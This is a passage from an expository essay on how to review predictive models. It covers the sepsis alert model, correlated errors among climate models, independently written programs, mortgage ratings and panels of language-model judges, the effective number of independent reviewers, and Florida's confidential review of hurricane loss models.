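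The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, scoring each visit once gives 0.90, but scoring every prediction, made at 15-minute intervals throughout the stay, gives 0.76. Both figures are correct, and a seller who could choose after seeing the results would naturally quote the higher one.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

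### When conditions change or the forecast changes the outcome

A good record is evidence of how well a model works under the conditions in which it was tested. The Michigan data ended in October 2019. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the university switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were far too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for an overstretched hospital to act on. No one could have predicted either problem from the 2019 scores.

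Unlike a hurricane forecast, a sepsis alert can also change the outcome it predicts. If a doctor responds early and prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can instead make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case it predicted.

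They found it somewhat reassuring that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version. But the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts, so the comparison can't show how much either version's alerts affected the records.

The same problem makes it impossible to score Imperial College's estimate of British COVID-19 deaths without government action, because the government acted.

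The best way to test a hospital model is to run it silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that silently testing both versions would have been ideal, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients and couldn't turn them off.

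## Agreement between models, and reviewers who share the modellers' assumptions

When outcomes are too rare or too distant to score a model, a reviewer can compare it with other models of the same thing. Climate scientists average dozens of models partly because it seems reassuring when separate teams' models give roughly the same answer, and AI developers use panels of language models to grade another model's work. Agreement is good evidence only if the models' errors are largely independent, because models that share a mistake will also agree.

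Suppose *n* models estimate the same quantity. Each has a random error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

If the errors were independent, *r* would be zero and the average of *m* models would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would be as informative as the *n* related ones:

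$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For 24 models, the effective number is about 7 if *r* is 0.1 and about 2 if it is 0.5. Adding more models soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models would have an effective number slightly below 2.

The formula applies to errors that average zero. If every model is also half a degree too warm for the same reason, the average will be half a degree too warm however many models there are. Comparing the models won't reveal this, because a shared error doesn't make their outputs differ. People often use the spread between models to measure uncertainty, but when the models share errors, the spread understates it.

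### When two reviewers miss the same faults

The same problem affects reviewers. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction *p* of serious faults, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both miss a fault is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If two reviewers each miss 40% of unsound models, both miss 16% when their misses are independent and 28% when the correlation between them is 0.5. If we also assume for simplicity that they never object to a sound model, one clean report multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1/0.4, or 2.5. Two clean reports multiply the odds by 6.25 if the misses are independent, but by only about 3.6 if they are correlated.

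A shared assumption can easily produce a correlation that high. Suppose reviewers all miss a quarter of serious faults because those faults lie in something the whole field takes for granted, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 40% of serious faults (25% + 15%), and any two reviewers both miss 28% (25% + 3%). Ten such reviewers would all miss just over 25%, so even ten clean reports would raise the odds that the model is sound by slightly less than fourfold. If each reviewer still missed 40% but their misses were fully independent, all ten would miss only about one fault in 10,000. A client can't tell from ten clean reports alone whether the reviewers shared an assumption.

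### Families of climate models

Climate scientists have measured shared errors among models more thoroughly than researchers in most fields. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) examined 24 models from the collection used for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and cloud cover, it mapped the difference between each model's simulation and observations from 1979 to 1999. The error maps of different models looked alike. For winter rainfall, the correlation between a model's errors and the average errors of all the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

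By one method, the 24 models carried only as much information as three or four independent ones. When Pennell and Reichler removed the errors common to all the models, the effective number of independent models rose only to between 7.5 and 9, depending on the method, so the remaining errors weren't independent either. They estimated that another model would add 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

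Some research centres had contributed more than one model, but this explains little of the result. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that closely resembled others, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Models across the whole field were still similar, probably because modellers used similar grids, numerical methods and approximations.

These figures depend on how an effective number is defined. The figure of 7.5 comes from a method that counts distinct patterns of error. If all the models are equally correlated, this is equivalent to replacing *r* with *r*² in the formula above, so 24 models with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 3.6 rather than 1.9. The study measured errors in simulating the recent climate, and two models with similar errors could still disagree about future warming.

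*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) used published descriptions to trace the code of 167 models back to 12 main families. It focused on atmospheric code because, according to *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023), clouds and other atmospheric processes probably cause most of the uncertainty about warming. Models in the same family often gave similar estimates of important climate properties.

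Counting related models as independent can change a headline figure such as climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The CMIP6 models gave higher sensitivities than the previous generation, CMIP5. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, grouped models whose maps of average temperature and air pressure over the twentieth century were very similar. The 37 CMIP6 models in their sample fell into 19 groups. One group contained five models from several institutions that all used the same atmospheric component from the UK Met Office.

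When Merrifield and colleagues gave each group equal weight, the median sensitivity in CMIP6 fell by 0.43°C, to 3.44°C. The median for CMIP5 fell by only 0.11°C, so more than 60% of the gap between the two generations disappeared. Much of the apparent rise had come from families of high-sensitivity models with several members each. The top of the CMIP6 range hardly changed, because at least two unrelated models had sensitivities above 5°C.

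Related models may agree because the part they share is right. All climate models try to conserve energy, for example. Modellers also copy code that works, so a family of models may be large because the original was good. Merrifield and colleagues account for this possibility in their method. Earlier versions used the same outputs to judge both quality and independence, and critics worried that as models improved and converged on the truth, the method would treat them as copies and give them less weight. The newer version uses separate outputs for each. The researchers also stress that limiting a family to one vote is not a judgement on the quality of its models.

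The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the agreement stronger evidence. If five models share a cloud scheme, the evidence for the scheme has to come from comparing it with real clouds, and that evidence would be just as strong if only one model used it. Correlating the models' errors instead of their outputs avoids part of the difficulty, since two models that are both right have no errors in common. This method requires observations, which exist for the recent climate but not for the climate of 2100.

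### Programs written separately

Models can make the same mistakes without sharing code. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This would work very well if the programs failed independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and agreed not to discuss it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

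The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in them. Every shared fault they had analysed appeared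 at both universities, so the students had not picked up the mistakes from classmates. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes.

This weakens the case for checking a model by writing a second version, but doesn't eliminate it. By the paper's counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. That is far above the average failure rate of 0.07%, but a second program would still usually have exposed the error. The students' programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and larger ones may behave differently.

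*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The researchers used the original instructions and varied the AI model, the software that controlled it and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131.

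Such improvements are harder to establish for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. As with the dam, joint failures would be so rare that testers could not expect to see enough of them.

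### Mortgage securities before 2008

The costliest known case of reviewers sharing the modellers' assumptions involved American mortgages. Banks combined thousands of home loans into a pool and sold claims on the payments in slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first losses, and the top one lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, used models to estimate the chance of loss on each slice, and gave the slices they rated safest their highest grade, AAA. Many investors had no model of their own and relied on the grade.

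The safety of the top slice depends more on whether borrowers default together than on how often they default. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting if prices fall and a 2% chance if they don't. Each borrower's overall chance of default is still 5%, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.17, but the top slice now loses money about one time in ten.

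The agencies assumed that defaults were correlated, but they underestimated how far house prices could fall everywhere at once, which would make borrowers in different states default together. Much of their data came from decades in which prices had fallen in some regions but not sharply across the whole country. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's never put more weight on scenarios of falling prices, even as prices reached unprecedented levels. In a 2007 speech, the fund manager Robert Rodriguez described a call in which Fitch staff said their model assumed prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. They said it would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year.

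Some bank analysts understood the danger of falling house prices. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reproduces a 2005 Lehman Brothers forecast for a pool of subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. In its worst scenario, called "meltdown", house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, a total of 14%, and losses reached about 17% of the pool. That was a reasonable estimate of the losses from such a fall, but the analysts gave the scenario a probability of only 5%. By 2012 the main national index had fallen by about 27%. A reviewer who checked only how the model turned house prices into losses could have passed it, because the error was in the probabilities of the price scenarios.

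Banks then made the problem worse by pooling the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and slicing the new pool again to create collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO looked well diversified because it held slices from many different pools across the country, but a national fall in house prices would hit all of those slices together. Because each slice was already near the bottom of its own pool, such a fall could wipe out most of them.

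Nate Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that S&P put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, and that about 28% did default. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Downgraded securities do not necessarily lose money, however, and Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, calculated that AAA-rated slices of ordinary mortgage pools had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is poor for the highest grade, but far better than the CDOs' record. One would expect this difference if the largest error was in the assumption about joint defaults, because CDOs depended on that assumption twice, first for the mortgages in each pool and then for the slices combined into the CDO.

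The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, and could take their business to another agency if they didn't like a rating. According to the Commission, Moody's revenue from rating such products grew from 199 million dollars in 2000 to 887 million in 2006, when it made up 44% of the company's total revenue. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its own model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

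*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found evidence that competition for this business affected the ratings. Agencies were more likely to depart from their models in the issuer's favour when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid more for CDO slices that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA, but those slices defaulted more often than those that only one of them had rated AAA.

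Payment by issuers can't fully explain the bad ratings, because people who lost their own money made the same mistake. In late 2007 Citigroup disclosed that it still held about 43 billion dollars of the supposedly safest CDO slices. A bank that knew they were bad would have sold them. Payment probably explains why the agencies stretched their models and had little reason to question them, but an honest agency free from pressure would still have given many bad ratings if it made the same assumption about house prices.

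### Language models as judges

AI developers increasingly use one language model to judge the answers of another, because human judges are slow and expensive. Some use a panel of several models and treat a unanimous verdict as reliable. Much of the evidence suggests that these panels are only as informative as a much smaller number of independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

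Kim and colleagues also showed how this distorts scores when one model grades another. A grading model marks a wrong answer correct if it would give the same answer itself, so graders overrated models that were less accurate than they were. They also underrated more accurate models, because they sometimes marked those models' right answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and those of a large Llama model, made by Meta, 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges tested still favoured similar models after the researchers allowed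 for differences in accuracy. The researchers too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If they had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some questions are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority view, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to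 reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Newer and stronger models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several panels of models to choose the better of two answers to 400 questions. The strongest panel was made up of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies. The open models in the table are smaller, and anyone can download them.

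| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Google models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of judges measures how much their errors overlap, not how many errors they make, so a panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate. Adding the open models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number and slightly improved the vote, but a panel of only the three best judges did better. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were less accurate and the panel of eleven did best. Someone choosing a panel therefore needs to know both how accurate the judges are and how much their errors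 overlap.

Results differ on whether a panel is better than its best single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best judge did about as well as the full panel or better. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports that a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions was worth only 2.6 independent votes but still did better than any one of them. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. But in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's models were with one another.

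In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from ten families to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases, a task without a single right answer, and measured how similar the texts were in meaning. On average, the 16 texts were as diverse as 1.69 completely different ones. Running one model repeatedly gave 1.43, so the other 15 models added very little. All the models followed the same instructions about structure and length, which probably made their texts more alike. The figure measures how similar the texts are, not whether they are wrong or share errors, so it isn't comparable with the effective numbers for judges. Still, people who consult several models to hear different views may get less variety than they hope for.

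### Finding a more independent reviewer

To be independent, a reviewer has to differ from the modellers in something that could have caused the error. Working for a different organisation is not enough, as the climate models, the student programmers and the AI judges all show.

Reviewers who want to avoid sharing the modellers' assumptions can often start most easily with the data. The team that rebuilt the London epidemic model reused the original hospital admission rates, so it could not have found errors in them. A reviewer who collects new data, or at least goes back to the raw records, might find such errors. The Berkeley Earth group, for example, built a new global temperature record from many more weather stations than earlier records had used.

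A different method can expose errors that a second version of the same method would repeat. The team that rebuilt the epidemic model found a bug this way. The method can be much simpler than the original, as Keepin's hand calculations for the energy scenarios were. Florida paid for a public hurricane model partly to give its regulators something to compare with the private ones.

Reviewers' training is harder to vary, because most qualified reviewers have the same training as the model's builders. Someone from a neighbouring field may question what specialists take for granted. A historian of house prices might have been more useful to Moody's in 2005 than another expert in mortgage models. Outsiders also make mistakes that a specialist wouldn't, so they are usually better as a second reviewer than as the only one.

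A reviewer who gains from finding faults has a reason to look where others don't. In *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis (2010) describes how the fund manager Michael Burry read the documents behind individual mortgage securities and bet against the ones that looked worst. But someone with a stake in a model's failure may exaggerate its faults, so their criticism is most useful when others can check it, as Häfele and Rogner checked Keepin's.

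Clients can also measure independence directly. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to find out which mistakes AI judges share. A client could do the same with human reviewers by giving each of them an old model with known faults and comparing what they miss. The best second reviewer may be one who finds fewer faults overall but more of those the first reviewer missed. If the first reviewer misses 40% of faults, a second who also misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 28% undetected. A second who misses 60%, but independently of the first, leaves 24%.

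## What reviewers are allowed to see

Reviewers can check only what they are allowed to see, even if they share none of the modellers' assumptions. Keepin could critique the IIASA energy scenarios in detail because he worked at the institute and had the input files. The Michigan researchers could score the predictions of Epic's sepsis model but could not examine the model itself. Access to models became a political issue in the United States in the 1970s, when the government began to base energy policy on models that only its own staff could run.

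### Energy models in the 1970s

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the Federal Energy Administration built the Project Independence Evaluation System, a computer model of how prices, regulations and new supplies would affect American energy use. Officials used its results during a long fight over oil price controls. Members of Congress voted on the policies, but they could not run the model or easily find out what assumptions it was built on.

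The Energy Conservation and Production Act of 1976 required the agency to supply full documentation of the model's structure and numbers, and then of how to operate it. The agency also had to give congressional committees access to the model and let members of Congress use it on the agency's computer.

Reviewers can learn different things from reading about a model than from running it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Energy Laboratory, who assessed energy models for the electricity industry's research institute, distinguished four levels of review.

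| Level | What the reviewers work with | What they are well placed to find |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Published papers about the model | Disputed theory, missing factors |
| Overview | Technical documentation and computer code | Differences between the code and the description |
| Independent audit | Tests that the reviewers design and the modellers run | Strange results when inputs change |
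| In-depth assessment | The model itself, under the reviewers' control | Faults that appear only when someone alters or replaces parts of it |

Each level of review costs more than the one before. One person with access to a library can review the literature, but an in-depth assessment needs specialists who have time to learn a large program that other people wrote. An independent audit avoids much of that expense because the modellers run the program for the reviewers. The reviewers then have to trust that the modellers ran what they were asked to run, and they can't easily test new suspicions after they leave.

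Texas tried the most expensive level of review. The state produced much of the country's oil and gas, so it had a large stake in federal forecasts that supported price controls or limits on burning gas. In the late 1970s a state energy council obtained the Midterm Energy Forecasting System, the successor to the Project Independence model, and had researchers in Texas evaluate it. *Texas National Energy Modeling Project* (1980), edited by Milton Holloway, gives an account of the work, which its subtitle describes as "an experience in large-scale model transfer".

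Moving a model to new users tests its documentation severely, because they can't ask a colleague what a variable means. Unlike a federal reviewer, Texas also had a motive to find faults. By then the Energy Information Administration had taken over the federal models and had an office to oversee its own analyses and give outsiders access to them.

Congress could order a federal agency to hand over its model. A private company that sells storm models, credit models or AI systems has a reason to refuse, because competitors could copy whatever it discloses.

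### How Florida reviews secret models

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers wanted to justify higher premiums with catastrophe models whose workings the modelling companies kept secret. In 1995, Florida's legislature created a panel of experts to judge the models. Under the Florida Statutes' section on the *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, an insurer requesting a rate change must use methods the Commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them. This rule stops insurers from quietly altering a model's results, but they can still choose among the accepted models.

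The companies would not reveal their secrets in public meetings, because competitors could attend or order a transcript. They were willing to share everything if the information stayed confidential and under their control. The Commission therefore sends its Professional Team, a group of specialists, to examine each model at the company's own offices. Since 2005 the law has also let the commissioners discuss trade secrets in closed meetings.

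The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains the rules for this review. The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year, and the 2025 edition added standards on the use of AI. A modelling company then has a year to submit a document explaining, with evidence, how its model meets each standard. The Commission's Professional Team checks the document for gaps, called deficiencies, which the company must fill by a deadline or drop out. The Team then sends the company a letter of questions and spends several days on site.

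If the Team finds that a model breaks a standard, the company may propose a correction. The reviewers can respond to the proposal but must not tell the company how to fix the problem, because they would then be checking their own work. The company can correct the problem during the visit, ask for a second visit, withdraw, or take its case to the Commission.

At the closed meeting, the company hands out numbered copies of its slides and collects them before anyone leaves the room. The commissioners may not vote there. They return to a public session, where the company explains how the model meets each standard and the commissioners vote by roll call. The model needs a majority on every standard, and a company whose model fails can appeal.

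Even in the closed meeting, the company must withhold anything that its contracts with third parties forbid it to disclose, so a commissioner may have to vote without seeing material that a data supplier has restricted.

### Four days at Impact Forecasting

Impact Forecasting, part of the insurance broker Aon, submitted a new version of its Florida hurricane model in November 2024. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the model describes a visit from 22 to 25 April 2025. The reviewers were a statistician, who led the team, a meteorologist, an engineer, an actuary and a computer scientist. A hydrologist observed, and one commissioner, an actuary at the state-backed insurer Citizens, attended. Nineteen people from the modelling side took part.

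The reviewers began with the new version's estimate of average annual hurricane loss across the state, before deductibles, which was 20.1% higher than the previous version's. Changes to the hazard part of the model, such as the set of simulated storms and the shape of their winds, added 12.7%. Changes to the vulnerability part added 6.3%, after the company recalibrated its damage curves with claims from five hurricanes between 2016 and 2022.

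The Team had sent 32 numbered questions in advance. In some it asked for explanations of the method, and in others it pointed to results that looked wrong. For example, under the standards masonry houses should generally have lower losses than wooden ones, but in a few counties the model's average loss was lower for wooden houses. The company answered that the two groups of houses differed in age, roof type and location, and showed that in some counties the masonry houses were older. This is a good explanation, and the Team could check it against a separate form in which the modellers change one feature of a house and hold the rest fixed.

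The reviewers also asked about two forms that should have shown the same losses but didn't. The company had run the model with 100 samples for one form and five for the other. They asked to see a step-by-step calculation of the losses for a single ZIP code in Duval County, and a table of the 1,000 worst simulated years with each hurricane listed separately.

On site, the reviewers read the code that calculates the winds, the pressure on roofs and walls, and the rise in repair costs after a big storm. They compared variables in the code with the equations in the documentation. They also watched animations of a storm coming ashore and of the same storm moving more slowly over rougher ground, to see whether the winds changed as physics requires. In MIT's terms, this combines an overview with an independent audit. The reviewers chose many of the tests, but the company ran the model.

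The report opens with a single deficiency: the company had left some cells blank in a table of how often hurricanes strike. A deficiency is a gap in the submission, so the model could still have had other faults. The reviewers also discussed two errors that were more serious, both of which the company had found itself.

The first was a bug in a new feature called Chance of Loss, which separates the probability that a building suffers any damage from the amount of damage if it does. While finalising its submission, the company had noticed odd losses for household contents and living expenses and traced them to the code. The reviewers compared the old code with the new and examined the tests of the correction.

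The second error was in a table showing how much features such as stronger roofs reduce damage. Someone had copied figures for masonry buildings into the form incorrectly, and the mistake carried over into a second form. The company found the mistake while preparing answers to a letter in which the Team had asked it to explain changes in the second form. It promised to automate the copying and, after a discussion of the need for better testing, presented a written plan to improve it.

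The reviewers marked all 35 standards as verified. The company told them that the model had not changed since the submission, and they recorded no scientific faults discovered during the visit. That could mean that the model was good, that the company had fixed any faults beforehand, or that the reviewers missed some. Nobody planted known errors in the model to test the reviewers, so the report can't show which explanation is right.

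The copying error does suggest that a review can help catch mistakes before it starts. A company that expects five specialists to read its tables has a reason to check them first, and a specific question can help it find the cell that is wrong.

### The university model

A month later, the Professional Team spent three days on the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which researchers at Florida International University and several partner institutions maintain. Only the computer scientist was the same among the five reviewers. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the public model is useful for comparison.

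| | Impact Forecasting | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent in advance | 32 | 26 |
| Deficiencies | 1 | 4 |
| Change in average annual loss | +20.1% | +0.8% |
| Claims from Hurricane Ian (2022) | Used | Not used |
| New general sensitivity analysis | None | None since 2010 |
| Standards verified | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The reviewers caught an error that the modellers had missed. The submission listed the insured losses that past hurricanes would cause today, and two different storms from 1926 had the same figure, $5,831,591,937. When the Team asked why, the modellers admitted that one was wrong. Some storm names in the model's output had not matched the names in the form, and a person adjusting them by hand had duplicated a loss. A careful reader of the published table could have spotted the duplicate without seeing the code.

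The visit also led to a corrected damage form, several corrected flowcharts and new loss estimates for Hurricane Irma. These changes were worthwhile, but most were to the description of the model rather than the model itself.

The report also shows that an accepted model can rely on old data. The modellers used repair costs from 2008 and had not checked their predictions of damage to interiors and utilities against observations after 2004. Their estimates of how repair costs jump after a disaster came from storms between 1995 and 2005. They had struggled to add later storms because CoreLogic, which had a competing hurricane model, had bought the price index they used.

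One standard requires modellers to have tested how the results respond when several inputs vary at once. The public model's team relied on an analysis submitted in 2010, and the reviewers verified that the model met the standard. The Commission has since decided that every modeller must submit a new analysis under the 2027 standards, and then at least every second revision.

Although the model is called "public", the university's computer science team carries out every run. An insurer supplies its own data and receives the results. Outsiders can read the team's papers and technical documents, which gives them roughly the access that MIT's researchers would have needed for a literature review and part of an overview.

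### What acceptance is worth

The Commission accepted both models under its 2023 standards. The law requires it to decide whether models are "accurate or reliable" but doesn't define either word. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results on repeated use, without known bias. A panel can apply these definitions, but a homeowner would probably expect "accurate" to mean that the model's loss estimates are about right.

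Repeatability is easier to show than accuracy. The public model's team simulated 62,000 years of storms, enough to bring the random error in average losses below 2.5% in every county, but a model with the wrong damage curve could have equally low random error.

The Commission accepted both versions of Impact Forecasting's model, but their loss estimates differed widely in some places. For wooden houses, the new version's losses were 123.7% higher than the old version's in one Hillsborough County ZIP code and 48% lower in one Monroe County ZIP code. The reviewers had picked these examples because they were extreme, and the company gave reasons for both differences. Still, insurers could use the old figure in one rate filing and the new one in a later filing.

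The Commission pays less attention to differences between companies' models because it reviews each one independently. Every company has to run its model on the same set of insured properties and report the results by area, and the Commission puts the final submissions of accepted models online, so outsiders can compare them. The procedure does not require the commissioners to ask why two accepted models give different losses for the same street, even though a large gap would show that at least one of them was wrong.

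Insurance claims from real storms would be a better test, but the evidence is incomplete. The reviewers of Impact Forecasting's model examined county maps comparing modelled losses with claims from Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, but did not record how closely the two matched. The company had also used claims from all three storms to calibrate the model, so a close match would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

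The public model's team left out Ian because there were too few claims, and could not resolve problems with its data from Michael. At the reviewers' request, the team ran a statistical test on 12 comparisons of actual and modelled losses on commercial residential property. If the model had no average error, a gap at least as large as the one found would arise 5.7% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the model passed. But with only 12 comparisons, the test would detect a true average error of that size only about half the time, which is close to how often the Basel backtest detects a doubled exception rate. A result so near the cut-off is, if anything, mild evidence that the model has an average error.

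Claims also reflect more than wind damage. Impact Forecasting's modellers said that lawsuits and the way Floridians make claims had affected the claims from Irma, and through them the damage curves. The public model's team could not separate flood losses from wind losses where insurers had mixed them. One standard forbids modellers from making one part of a model compensate for bias in another, and in both reviews the Team saw no evidence of anyone doing so deliberately. But calibration can have the same effect unintentionally. For example, a curve fitted after a wave of lawsuits may overstate losses once the law changes.

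The 2025 standards include a form for comparing each model with claims from Citizens. If every company uses the same claims, the commissioners will be able to see which models come closest to them. But the form is on the list of trade-secret items, so a company that considers its results secret can keep them from the public.

The Commission's published history lists only the models it accepted, so outsiders can't use the list to count refusals. Applied Research Associates appears for every set of standards from 1999 to 2021 but not for 2023, and two other companies last appear in 1998 and 2000. A company may be missing because it failed, withdrew or never applied. Outright refusals are unlikely under the Commission's procedure, because a company has several chances to correct its model and can withdraw before a vote.

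If the Commission accepts nearly every model that reaches a vote, an outsider learns little from a pass. The review may still help by improving weak models or discouraging companies from submitting them, but the certificate alone doesn't show how much it has helped. The individual reports are more informative. For example, a reader can learn from them that a sensitivity analysis dates from 2010.

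The commissioners depend heavily on the Professional Team. In November 2025, five of the Commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those reserved for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. Unless the state fills those seats, the commissioners who vote on the next round of models in mid-2027 will have to accept much of the science without checking it themselves.

### A forecast that no code review could settle

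Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, is one of the largest catastrophe modelling companies. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, it asked a small group of hurricane scientists how many storms to expect over the next five years. In 2006 it replaced the long-term average in its main model with a higher five-year rate, which raised expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by about 40%.

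The Florida Commission's standards required models to base storm frequency on the historical record, and the version of the RMS model used for insurers' rate filings kept the long-term average. But the Commission has no power over the price of reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. Paige St. John reported in the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* in 2010 that reinsurers used the higher storm frequency, and that Florida homeowners paid for part of the resulting increase in reinsurance prices through their premiums.

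Only four hurricanes struck the mainland United States from 2006 to 2010, about half the usual number. None was a major hurricane (Category 3 or above), and none hit Florida.

This looks like a clear failure, but five years is a short test. Suppose that major hurricanes normally strike the mainland 0.6 times a year, and that the forecast raised this to 0.8. If strikes are independent, the chance of five years without one is

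$$e^{-0.6 \times 5} \approx 5.0\% \quad\text{or}\quad e^{-0.8 \times 5} \approx 1.8\%$$

The quiet years were unlikely under either rate, and only about 2.7 times as likely under the old rate as under the new one. By the end of 2010, someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible in 2006 should have given the old one about a 73% chance of being right.

Full access to the RMS hurricane model would not have helped a reviewer much in 2006. The reviewer could have read all the code and confirmed that it used the scientists' rate correctly, but the rate itself was doubtful. It came from the judgment of a few people who had just watched two extraordinary seasons. To challenge it, a reviewer needed to know whom RMS had asked, what it had asked them, and how well such forecasts had done before.

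## Model review inside banks and by their regulators

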